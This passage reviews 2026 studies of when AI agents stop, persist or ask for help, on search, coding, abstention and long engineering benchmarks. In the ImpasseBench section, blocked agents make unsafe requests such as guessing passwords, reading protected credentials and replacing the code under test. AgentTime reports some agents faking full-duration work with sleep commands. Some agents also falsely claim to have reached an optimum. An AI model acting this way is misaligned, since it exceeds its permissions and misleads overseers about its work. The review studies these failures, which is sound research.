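Agents may instead have recognised the bad results but still expected more searching to help. This may explain part of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, since it overestimated its chances of success if it continued. It does not explain the behaviour of the other small models, which usually did not answer even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

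Finally, an agent might reasonably resist leaving the tool because that meant giving up the search for evidence, so the researchers added a slower backup tool that always worked. By their fourth action on a failing main tool, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, so these two models could readily drop a failing source when they had an alternative. Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%, even though the prompt suggested the backup for this situation.

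### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the harness

Some agents don't follow a stopping rule even when given one, so the lack of a rule does not seem to be their only problem. Zhang and colleagues told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this instruction to some extent, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the small models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not make them stop at five either.

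The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule. After five useless judgements in a row, it removed the search and lookup tools, so the agent could only answer. The table compares the conditions for two of the models.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-8B contrast | Qwen3-32B success | Qwen3-32B contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
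| Permission and stated budget | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Permission, budget and price per search | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Permission and stated rule | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Enforced rule | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 47.8% | +0.20 | 57.8% | +0.19 |

The contrast under the enforced rule is positive by design, because the harness does the counting. The gain in success is more informative, at between 2.6 and 9.7 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents also no longer answered later when the budget doubled. But for Qwen3-32B, just stating the budget worked about as well, so a user who cares only about correct answers might not need the rule.

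Much of the gain also came from making agents answer at all. In a control experiment, the harness replaced the agent's judgements with random ones that were "useless" equally often. This alone gave Llama-3.1-8B 3.5 of its 6.4 extra points and Qwen2.5-7B 3.4 of its 4.5. It gave Qwen3-8B only 0.5 of its 2.6, so the timing of the judgements mattered more for that model.

A fixed rule can also make an agent stop too early. The researchers set the limit at five failures using practice questions where the tool never recovered after more than three. When they let the tool recover after five, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%.

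### A partial exception, and agents that think longer

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without prompting, stopped partly because of the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. It answered on 69 of 100 questions with a failing tool. It still sometimes kept going too long, running out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success on a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all six failure patterns was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

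Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode made it much quicker to stop, though not more responsive to the evidence. It gave an answer on 97% of questions when the tool was failing, up from 11% with reasoning off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before getting any genuine result. Its average success across the four failure patterns tested still rose from 46% to 54%, because it could answer many of the questions without the tool. Stopping this early could do more harm in tasks where the model can't answer from memory.

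Training Search-R1 to search did not teach it to stop in response to failed searches. When its search tool was failing, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole budget on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop if the tool had been failing for longer.

### Coding tasks that an agent cannot finish

A coding agent that lacks permission to edit a file can't fall back on guessing, as an agent with a broken search tool can, and the right move may be to ask for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called ImpasseBench, which takes 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects, all solvable under normal conditions, and obstructs them in twelve ways.

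Six of these blockers are lasting barriers that the researchers class as needing outside help, such as a full disk or source files that only an administrator can change. Three prevent the agent from testing its work but still let it write a fix. Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed calls. In the last, the reported bug is already gone. An agent that asks for help at the first error will fail the tasks with temporary faults, while one that never stops will waste its budget on the lasting barriers.

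For most blockers, the researchers defined a step by which the agent had seen enough evidence to show what was wrong. If source files are write-protected, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. If a package is missing, it must have seen the import fail and then failed to install the package. For a lost connection to the test environment, the rule requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault fails twice and then recovers. A program applied these rules to the recorded commands and outputs.

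This shows that the evidence was available to the agent, but not that the agent understood it. The search experiment provides better evidence of understanding because it recorded the agents' own judgements. ImpasseBench is closer to real work and covers more capable models.

Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 trajectories from eight models, with and without a tool for requesting help. Without the tool, 98.6% of runs at the six lasting barriers gathered sufficient evidence, on average by about step 7 or 8. Yet 33.5% used all 80 steps. Agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after the evidence was sufficient, and only a fifth of runs ended within ten steps.

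Here too, agents could stop without falsely claiming success. Even without the special tool, they could end the run, mark the repair as unverified and explain why. But the command for this was called `task_complete`, so an agent with no repair to submit might reasonably have thought it did not apply.

Further work may not have been hopeless at every barrier. A later experiment tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on different tasks with the same kinds of barriers. At five of the six barriers, no run produced a working repair before the researchers restored the environment. When a package was missing, however, the agent solved 46 of 100 tasks without asking for help, so some of what ImpasseBench counts as over-persistence at that barrier may have been good work. This hardly changes the overall result, because missing packages made up only 6% of the main study's runs at lasting barriers.

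### Eight models with very different habits

Two models ran out of budget in nearly nine runs out of ten, two in nearly half, and four almost never, for an average of 33.5%. The table's first column of figures shows success on unobstructed tasks, and the other columns cover the six lasting barriers.

| Model | Normal tasks solved | Calls after sufficient evidence | Ran out of budget | Ran out of budget with help tool | Runs with an unsafe request |
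|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 60 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 68 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 22 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 15 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

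Two agents that use up the same budget may also use it very differently. After the connection to the test environment was lost, 79% of Kimi K2.5's calls were exact repeats of earlier ones, compared with only 6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku kept varying its commands even though none could get through, so a harness that checks only for repeated commands would miss its failure while detecting Kimi's.

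The researchers also counted unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords, trying to read protected credentials, and replacing the code under test with a substitute. They included requests that the environment refused. At the lasting barriers, 3.8% of runs contained at least one unsafe request, and more than half of these runs came from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues relate this behaviour to incidents such as the one at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which a later section covers.

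Unsafe requests seem connected with being blocked, since none occurred in normal runs or in runs with temporary faults. The paper stresses that every unsafe request came after the evidence was sufficient, but this is weaker evidence of a connection because that point came so early that most of a long run lay after it. Long persistence alone does not explain the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually used its whole budget but seldom made an unsafe request, while GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself and made them in 4% of runs.

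### A tool for asking for help

In the second half of the runs, agents had a tool called `escalate_to_human` and instructions to use it for lasting problems they could not fix. Calling it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the problem and the help needed.

The researchers compared pairs of runs, one with the tool and one without, where the evidence became sufficient in both. With the tool, the share of runs that ran out of budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after the evidence became sufficient fell from 39 to 17.5. The share with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents with the tool didn't find the evidence any earlier, so the difference came from what they did once they had it.

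Agents received the tool and its instructions together, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. The instructions made it clear that not finishing was acceptable. As with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the search experiment, agents may persist partly because nobody has told them they don't have to finish.

Unsafe requests may have fallen because agents with a legitimate way out had less reason to seek an illegitimate one, or because shorter runs gave them fewer chances to make an unsafe request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these effects.

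Agents rarely asked for help too soon, but those that did gave up on tasks they might have completed. Of the 816 runs with the tool in which the test environment failed twice and then recovered, ten ended in a request for help, nine from GPT-5.6 Terra and one from Kimi K2.5. None of the ten had written any repair. In 14 other runs by the same two models, the fault also first appeared while the agent was editing a file, but the agent carried on. Eight of those runs produced a repair that passed the tests. Terra was also among the quickest to stop when it faced a lasting barrier, so a benchmark that measured only over-persistence would have missed its early requests for help.

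A request for help is also more useful if someone else can continue the work from it. GPT-5.6 Terra, used as an automatic judge, rated 74% of 3,149 tickets as sufficient for this. Nearly all the tickets described the blocker and the help needed, but 36% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked.

### A reminder when the evidence is complete

Qwen3-Coder 30B used the new tool to request help in only 20% of runs that hit lasting barriers. It usually ended the run and marked the repair as unverified, which is honest but doesn't get anyone to remove the obstacle. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness that checked for telltale combinations of errors. When it found one, it listed the errors, reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible, and offered a partly completed ticket, though the agent could ignore all of this.

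The monitor was tested on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued with its remaining steps. Across five lasting barriers, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

These averages understate the monitor's effect where it intervened, because they include runs with a lost connection. The monitor gave no reminders there, since repeated connection errors do not show whether an outage is temporary. Excluding those runs, success rose from 7 to 85 of 408 runs. About half of the 85 successes came from tasks with write-protected source files, where agents asked for help in 79 of 102 runs, up from 4. But the benefit depends on help arriving every time, which is less likely with real colleagues than with a script.

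On 149 tasks without obstacles, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The difference is probably chance, since the monitor sent no reminders on any of these tasks. However, the result did not pass the strict test the study had set for showing that the monitor did no harm, because the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

### Do more capable models stop better?

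In ImpasseBench, a model's skill at repairing software is a poor predictor of whether it stops when it should. The two GPT-5.6 models were the best at both, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as good at repairs and made about five times as many calls after it had enough evidence to stop. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved more normal tasks than its 30B counterpart but also persisted longer when blocked.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of tasks, including travel bookings, bank transfers and documents. Each of its 263 tasks has two versions. The agent should carry out the first, but the second has a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that gives it a reason to refuse or ask first. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so it cannot do well by always refusing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored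 59.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks in which they should act and 59% of those in which they should hold back. In some tasks, the reason to hold back emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to hold back in these tasks, a tool had already given them the relevant information. This looks like the gap that Chen and colleagues found, although an agent may receive a warning without understanding its significance.

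Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. Open-weight and proprietary models were about equally good at completing tasks, for example, but the proprietary ones correctly abstained 62% of the time and the open-weight ones 53%. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models tended to get better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining, while the Claude family improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and the Gemini family by 22.

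The models differ in age and training as well as size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly held back more often than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash (65% against 44%), so a more capable model can be better at this, but the results suggest that more capable models aren't always better. None of the three experiments tested a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model as the agent, and these may behave differently.

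In *Agentic Abstention* (2026), Luo, Wen and Wang made some shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks impossible, then measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Zhang and colleagues note that this study gave agents a fixed search budget, which in their own experiments acted as a deadline. A model that stops sooner under such a budget may be better at recognising an impossible task, or it may just be responding to the limit. A comparison of larger and smaller models would also have to vary the budget to distinguish these explanations.

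## How well do agents time their stops on long engineering tasks?

An agent that runs into a write-protected file should ask for help, and an observer can identify the step at which it knew enough to do so. Many engineering tasks have no clear step at which the agent should stop. For example, an agent speeding up a program can nearly always make it slightly faster, so whether it stops too early or too late depends on whether further gains would be worth the extra time.

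In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such stops on two benchmarks that grade intermediate versions of the work. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The researchers ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times on each task, which gave 665 usable runs. They also analysed 1,517 public runs on FrontierSWE by nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks with a 20-hour budget each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. Most of the results below come from the 724 FrontierSWE runs that have a complete record of grades.

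Both benchmarks score agents from 0 to 100 and keep the best version an agent submits, so an agent can't lower its score by continuing.

### Agents leave after handing in work

On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, at a median of 53% of that limit. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but 98.5% of these early endings came shortly after a graded submission, so the agents had probably stopped on their own after submitting. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.5 ending 97% of its AutoLab runs early and GLM-5.2 only 38%.

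Submitting work predicted a stop much better than how well the work was going did. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for other submissions in the same runs. Overall, runs with higher scores were no more likely to stop, but some finer comparisons suggest that agents responded weakly to the score. On FrontierSWE, for instance, an agent was 7 percentage points more likely to stop soon after a submission that passed the median final score of other models.

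The agents' final messages on AutoLab rarely mentioned time. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 87% of them, and to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns in about a quarter. Other runs of the same model later overtook 24% of the runs that claimed an optimum and 46% of those with other completion claims, so claiming an optimum was somewhat informative. In about 11% of the stops, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there, so these stops were not really decisions.

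To estimate how much agents lose by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and within 5 points of the stopped run when it stopped. By the deadline, these runs had gained 4.8 more points on AutoLab and 7.2 more on FrontierSWE. The stopped agents might have gained less, since agents that keep working may do so because they have better ideas left. Stricter matching on AutoLab that also considered recent progress gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points, but no matching can fully rule out this possibility.

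Agents get no credit for unused time on these benchmarks, so any expected gain is a reason to continue. But a user who pays by the hour might not think a gain of 4.8 points is worth up to two-thirds of a budget, in which case many of these stops would not count as premature.

### What a dry spell predicts, and what headroom predicts

Averages do not show which runs should get more time. One obvious signal is stagnation, the time since a run last improved its best score. Engineers who train neural networks often use it, stopping when the score has not improved for a while. Another signal is headroom, how far the best score is below a reference level.

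Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so differences in task difficulty or model ability could not explain the results. On FrontierSWE, each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of a new best in the next 2.5% of the budget by 26%. On AutoLab, the odds fell by 8%, which could be due to chance. The time since the last improvement had no detectable effect on the size of the next one.

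Headroom did affect the size of the next improvement. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. These are big differences, since the average improvement was 14.2 points on AutoLab and 9.9 on FrontierSWE. A new best tends to land near the level that other runs reach, so a run far below that level gains more when it improves.

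A stopping rule based only on the time since the last best score would have treated two runs of GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task identically. At 35% of the budget, both had gone about 10% of the total budget without a new best score. One run had a score of 65 and gained another 22.7 points before it ended. The other had a score of 91 and gained 1.0.

Part of the headroom effect comes from runs that had barely scored. Over the next 10% of the budget, a run that was 10 points behind gained 2.4 points more than the others on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. Among runs that already had at least 5 points, the advantage was about half as large, at 1.2 points on AutoLab and 1.5 on FrontierSWE.

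### When another step is worth its cost

The researchers turned these findings into a stopping model. Let $x$ be the time since the last improvement and $g$ the headroom. The chance of a new best in the next step is $\pi(x)$, its expected size is $\mu(g)$, and a step costs $c$ points. The next step pays for itself if

$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g) > c$$

One assumption of the model is that the chance of a new best result falls or stays the same as time passes and as the time since the last new best grows. Another is that headroom affects the size of an improvement but not its chance, which roughly fits the measurements.

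Suppose the reference level in the GLM example is 95, so the two stalled runs are 30 and 4 points below it. Suppose also that each run has an 8% chance of a new best in the next step, and that a new best closes half the gap on average. The expected gain is then $0.08 \times 15 = 1.2$ points for the lower run and $0.08 \times 2 = 0.16$ for the higher. The researchers' own controller deducted 0.375 points per step to keep average time at half a budget. With that deduction, the lower run should continue and the higher run should stop.

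Recent progress would not easily change either decision. Even if the higher run had just improved and had a 16% chance of another new best, the expected gain would be 0.32 points, too little to justify continuing. The lower run should continue until its chance of a new best falls below 2.5%.

Stopping is best when headroom is so small that another step wouldn't be worth taking even if the agent had just made an improvement. This holds when looking further ahead, because headroom can only shrink and, under the model's assumptions, the chance of a new best will never exceed what it would be now if the agent had just improved. Continuing is best when headroom is large enough to make the next step worth taking despite the recent lack of improvement. Stagnation can change the decision only when headroom is between these two levels. In the recorded runs, accounting for stagnation left the decision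 about the next step unchanged 80% of the time on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

The assumption about dry spells may fail during a large rewrite. An agent can spend hours on code that doesn't improve its score until the last piece is in place, so its chance of a new best score rises as the dry spell goes on.

### Replaying other decisions on the recorded runs

The benchmarks recorded each grade and when it was given, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate how other policies would have scored. If a policy cuts a run short, its score is the best grade up to that moment. If it restarts the agent, they switch to another recorded run of the same model on the same task. The table shows the change in points.

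| Policy | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | One run with the same time limit | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart on quits and after a dry spell of 20% of the budget | Restart only on quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Replace a working run with a fresh one at 10% of the budget | Let the run continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Stop on headroom, and restart on quits | Best simple policy at the same average working time, half a budget | +5.9 | +5.4 |

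Restarting an agent after it quits helps because it uses the leftover time, but only if the harness keeps the best result from all attempts. Returning the last attempt's final version would score about 8 points less than a single run.

Restarting a stalled run discards work that the agent could have built on. On AutoLab, even after a run had gone 30% of the budget without improving, continuing it beat starting afresh by 6.2 points. In the experiments on failed bug repairs, well-timed restarts nearly doubled the success rate, but those agents had often settled on a wrong diagnosis and had no partial score to lose. An agent whose optimisation run has stalled usually already has a working program.

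The headroom policy checks the run after every 2.5% of the budget. It looks up how much other models' runs gained from a similar position and ends the run when the expected gain per hour falls below a set threshold. When the researchers used stagnation instead of headroom, the policy's advantage fell to 2.6 points on AutoLab and 1.2 on FrontierSWE. The advantage also shrinks when time is plentiful. At an average of one full budget, it is 2.1 points on AutoLab and 1.3 on FrontierSWE.

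Different models benefited from different policies on AutoLab. Stopping runs that had little room left to improve gained 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used nearly its whole budget, but almost nothing for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points from being restarted when it quit. DeepSeek's main error was continuing such runs for too long, and GPT-5.5's was quitting too soon.

The benchmark's paper, *AutoLab* (2026), concludes that willingness to keep testing and editing is the dominant predictor of success, and gives Claude Opus 4.6's long runs as its main example. The later runs only partly support this. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last in points gained per budget, but first and second in points gained per hour worked. Early hours are usually the most productive, so hourly rates favor agents that stop early. However, when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over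 the same early stretch, GPT-5.5 still ranked third and Gemini 3.1 Pro first. Their low scores therefore partly reflect when they stopped, which also distorts curves of score against time.

A headroom policy needs scores from other runs, which seriously limits its practical use. The researchers set the reference level at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task, and a new problem has no such scores. Using the highest possible score instead still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab but had no clear benefit on FrontierSWE, where agents score far below the maximum. Many real problems also have no known maximum. A model much better than its predecessors could pass the reference level while it still had a lot to gain, so the policy might stop it too early.

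### When the harness or the user asks for more

Replays cannot show what an agent would have done if it had not stopped. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by using a harness that prompted agents to keep working whenever they tried to finish early. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 12 or 24 hours for each of 25 tasks on software for training and running AI models.

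In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half of the budget. The median improvement was only about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, though in 22 of these the improvement was no more than 1%. The researchers also describe three agents that declared their work complete and then improved it after the prompt: GLM 5.3 Flash by 25%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14% and GPT-6 Astra by 7%. These are selected cases, and no comparison group was free to stop, so the study does not show how much of the late improvement came from refusing to let agents stop.

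Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks, comparing one long run with four short runs that together used the same computing time. The best short run scored 103% as high as the long run on small computational routines, but 77% as high on complete training or serving systems. Starting again seems to lower scores more when the work is large and its parts depend on each other.

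Users can also tell an agent how long to work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for three different durations on each of 222 tasks, from science questions to automated research. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, and its median run lasted 0.3 times the requested duration.

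An agent that finishes on time may not have worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. Asking an agent to work about 16 times longer raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks, partly because many of the tasks were questions or pass-or-fail jobs with no room to improve once solved. But working only briefly can lower the score on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

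### Work after the fix is already correct

Once a patch passes a bug-repair benchmark's tests, further work cannot raise its score. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long agents keep working after that point. A logging program saved the patch after every step, and the researchers ran the tests on each saved version after the run ended. The agents never saw the tests or their results.

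If the patch first passes at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$ steps, or a share $(S-F)/S$ of the run. The main experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and on a multilingual version covering nine programming languages. The step counts and shares in the table are medians over solved runs, and the last two columns cover all runs that ever reached a correct patch.

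| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | First correct patch | Last step | Steps after correct patch | First edit already correct | Correct patch lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | step 30 | 48 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | step 34 | 54 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | step 38 | 95 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | step 50 | 108 | 54% | 48% | 8% |

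Newer commercial models also kept going on SWE-bench Verified. The median lag was 54% of the run for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, though these runs were short and the lags were only 10 and 6 steps.

Agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps, depending on the setting, checking their work by running tests, writing new ones and building the project. They spent another 15–29% reading or searching the code. They rarely edited the program further, except for Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where edits made up 19% of the extra steps.

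In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one. More often, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, as Laguna-XS.2 did in 31% of such runs on the multilingual tasks.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories. Its figures imply that at most about 8% of all failed runs in the four settings in the table had ever held a passing patch. Under two of the three harnesses, the agent had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch in 60–69% of capable models' failures. The most common theme among these failures was that the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept changing it back and forth. This makes losing a passing patch sound more common than the 8% figure suggests, but editing the right function is a much looser standard than passing the tests.

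### How much of the checking is prudent?

An agent that stopped at its first correct patch would save a third to more than half of its steps. It can't do this reliably, because it doesn't see the benchmark's tests and has to judge the patch from its own evidence. The extra steps are also less wasteful than they look, because the researchers counted them only in runs where the patch was already right. In a run where the patch was wrong, the same checks could have led the agent to fix it.

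If agents submitted their first edit without further work, Qwen3-Coder would solve about 36% of the Verified tasks instead of 43.8%, and Laguna-XS.2 would solve about 25% of the multilingual tasks instead of 48%, according to a rough estimate based on figures from Cim and colleagues. Some of this loss would not be due to skipped checks, since a first edit may be only the first part of a planned change.

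Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, used a fairer starting point, the first complete solution. They tested ten agents on command-line tasks, then recreated and graded the state at the point when each agent first had a complete solution. Work after this point raised the share of correct solutions by 25.4 percentage points on average, and by at least 14.6 for every agent. At least on these tasks, agents would have done much worse if they had submitted their first complete solution.

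However, the agents' checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those. When the checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. If a second, independent round of equally good checks also found no error, this would rise to about 71%, by Bayes' rule. In practice the second round would probably add less, because an agent that has misread the task is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. Rerunning a test that has already passed adds almost nothing if the code has not changed.

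During a long termination lag, an agent can therefore check too much and still skip the checks it needs. A missed error does more harm when later work depends on it. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour 70% of the time after a successful stage and 23% after a failed one. The researchers found inherited defects in 73% of the later stages that failed, though hard features may also cause repeated failures by themselves.

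A harness can prevent some of this wasted effort without access to the tests. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a summary of a similar bug they had solved before and asked them, after each edit or test, how confident they were in the patch. The harness stopped the agent once its confidence was high enough. It also stopped agents that generate several patches from generating more when confidence was very low. With GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut costs by 19–55% across three agents, and the share of bugs solved never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

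Only part of the savings came from better stopping, since the harness ended work early on about 11% of bugs and the summaries also guided the repairs. In mini-SWE-agent, which produces a single patch, the number of model calls fell by about 8%. That is much less than the third or more that perfect stopping would save, although the two studies used different models.

### Stopping before a requested count is complete

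Some tasks make it clear when the work is done, such as finding 100 files that match a description. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents keep going until they reach the requested number. In its main task, the agent searches copies of three Python projects for matching items and submits them, while a verifier counts the valid ones and ignores duplicates.

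Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Both could check their verified count at any time. Instructions to track accepted items, past searches and how many items remained did not increase the number of completed tasks. With nine tasks in each group, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

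The researchers then tried two changes to simpler harnesses, on tasks that required 10 to 100 items. In the first, the harness blocked the agent from finishing before it reached the target number. In the second, the harness also tracked submitted items and searched pages, removed duplicates, and moved repeated searches on to new pages. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 31% to 47% with the first change and to 69% with the second. In another harness, the rate rose from 17% to 22% and then to 78%.

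Refusing to let an agent stop helps only if the agent uses the extra time for new work. On a second set of tasks, which involved small data checks and repairs, GPT-5.4 completed no items with the refusal alone and used its whole budget every time. It had completed none without the refusal either, so its problem there was probably difficulty using the harness rather than stopping too early.

The fuller controller kept count and also did part of the agent's job, because it could submit items that the agent had found but not yet handed in. In a test with GPT-4.1, removing this feature lowered success by 28 percentage points. With a more general memory of past actions and submissions, but without this feature, GPT-5.4 reached 72% on the search tasks. The memory almost eliminated duplicate submissions, but in all ten runs that still failed, the agent stopped before it reached the requested count.

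## Do research agents give up hypotheses that the evidence refutes?

Some research agents keep a hypothesis after noting that the data contradict it, and others drop one after a test too weak to count against it. Agents have to judge from their own experiments whether a hypothesis has failed, because a research question, unlike a request for 100 files, has no count that shows when the work is done.

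### Evidence and revision in eight scientific domains

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others the agent has to work out something hidden. It might identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates, infer a molecule's structure from its spectra, or reconstruct a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points.

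The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind today's best, and each agent could call its model only 20 to 40 times per task. The agents were good at the guided procedures, but even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn trajectories into graphs. It first labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments. It then linked them, for instance connecting a result to the hypothesis it contradicts, or an old hypothesis to its revision. A program searched the graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, meaning a result that the agent never used in a later judgement or hypothesis.

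By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of trajectories and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. In 71%, they never revised any hypothesis. The models differed considerably:

| Share of trajectories with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
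| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

The paper is inconsistent on some of these figures. The percentages above come from its detailed table, which roughly matches the headline results, but the appendix text gives the rate of revision after a refutation as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

### What the 26% and the 68% count

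The 26% is a share of all trajectories, including those in which no evidence refuted a hypothesis, so it does not show how often agents give up a hypothesis once the evidence is against it. The second and third rows of the table are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in nearly twice as many trajectories as those in which it left a contradiction unresolved, while for GPT-4o the two were about equally common. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the same trajectory can contain both.

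The 68% probably overstates how much important evidence agents ignored. One unused result puts a whole trajectory in this group, and the annotating model was instructed to count every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why the rate was highest in the routine procedures (82%) and lowest in the tasks that depend on testing hypotheses (60%). The model was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and each missing link can make a result look ignored.

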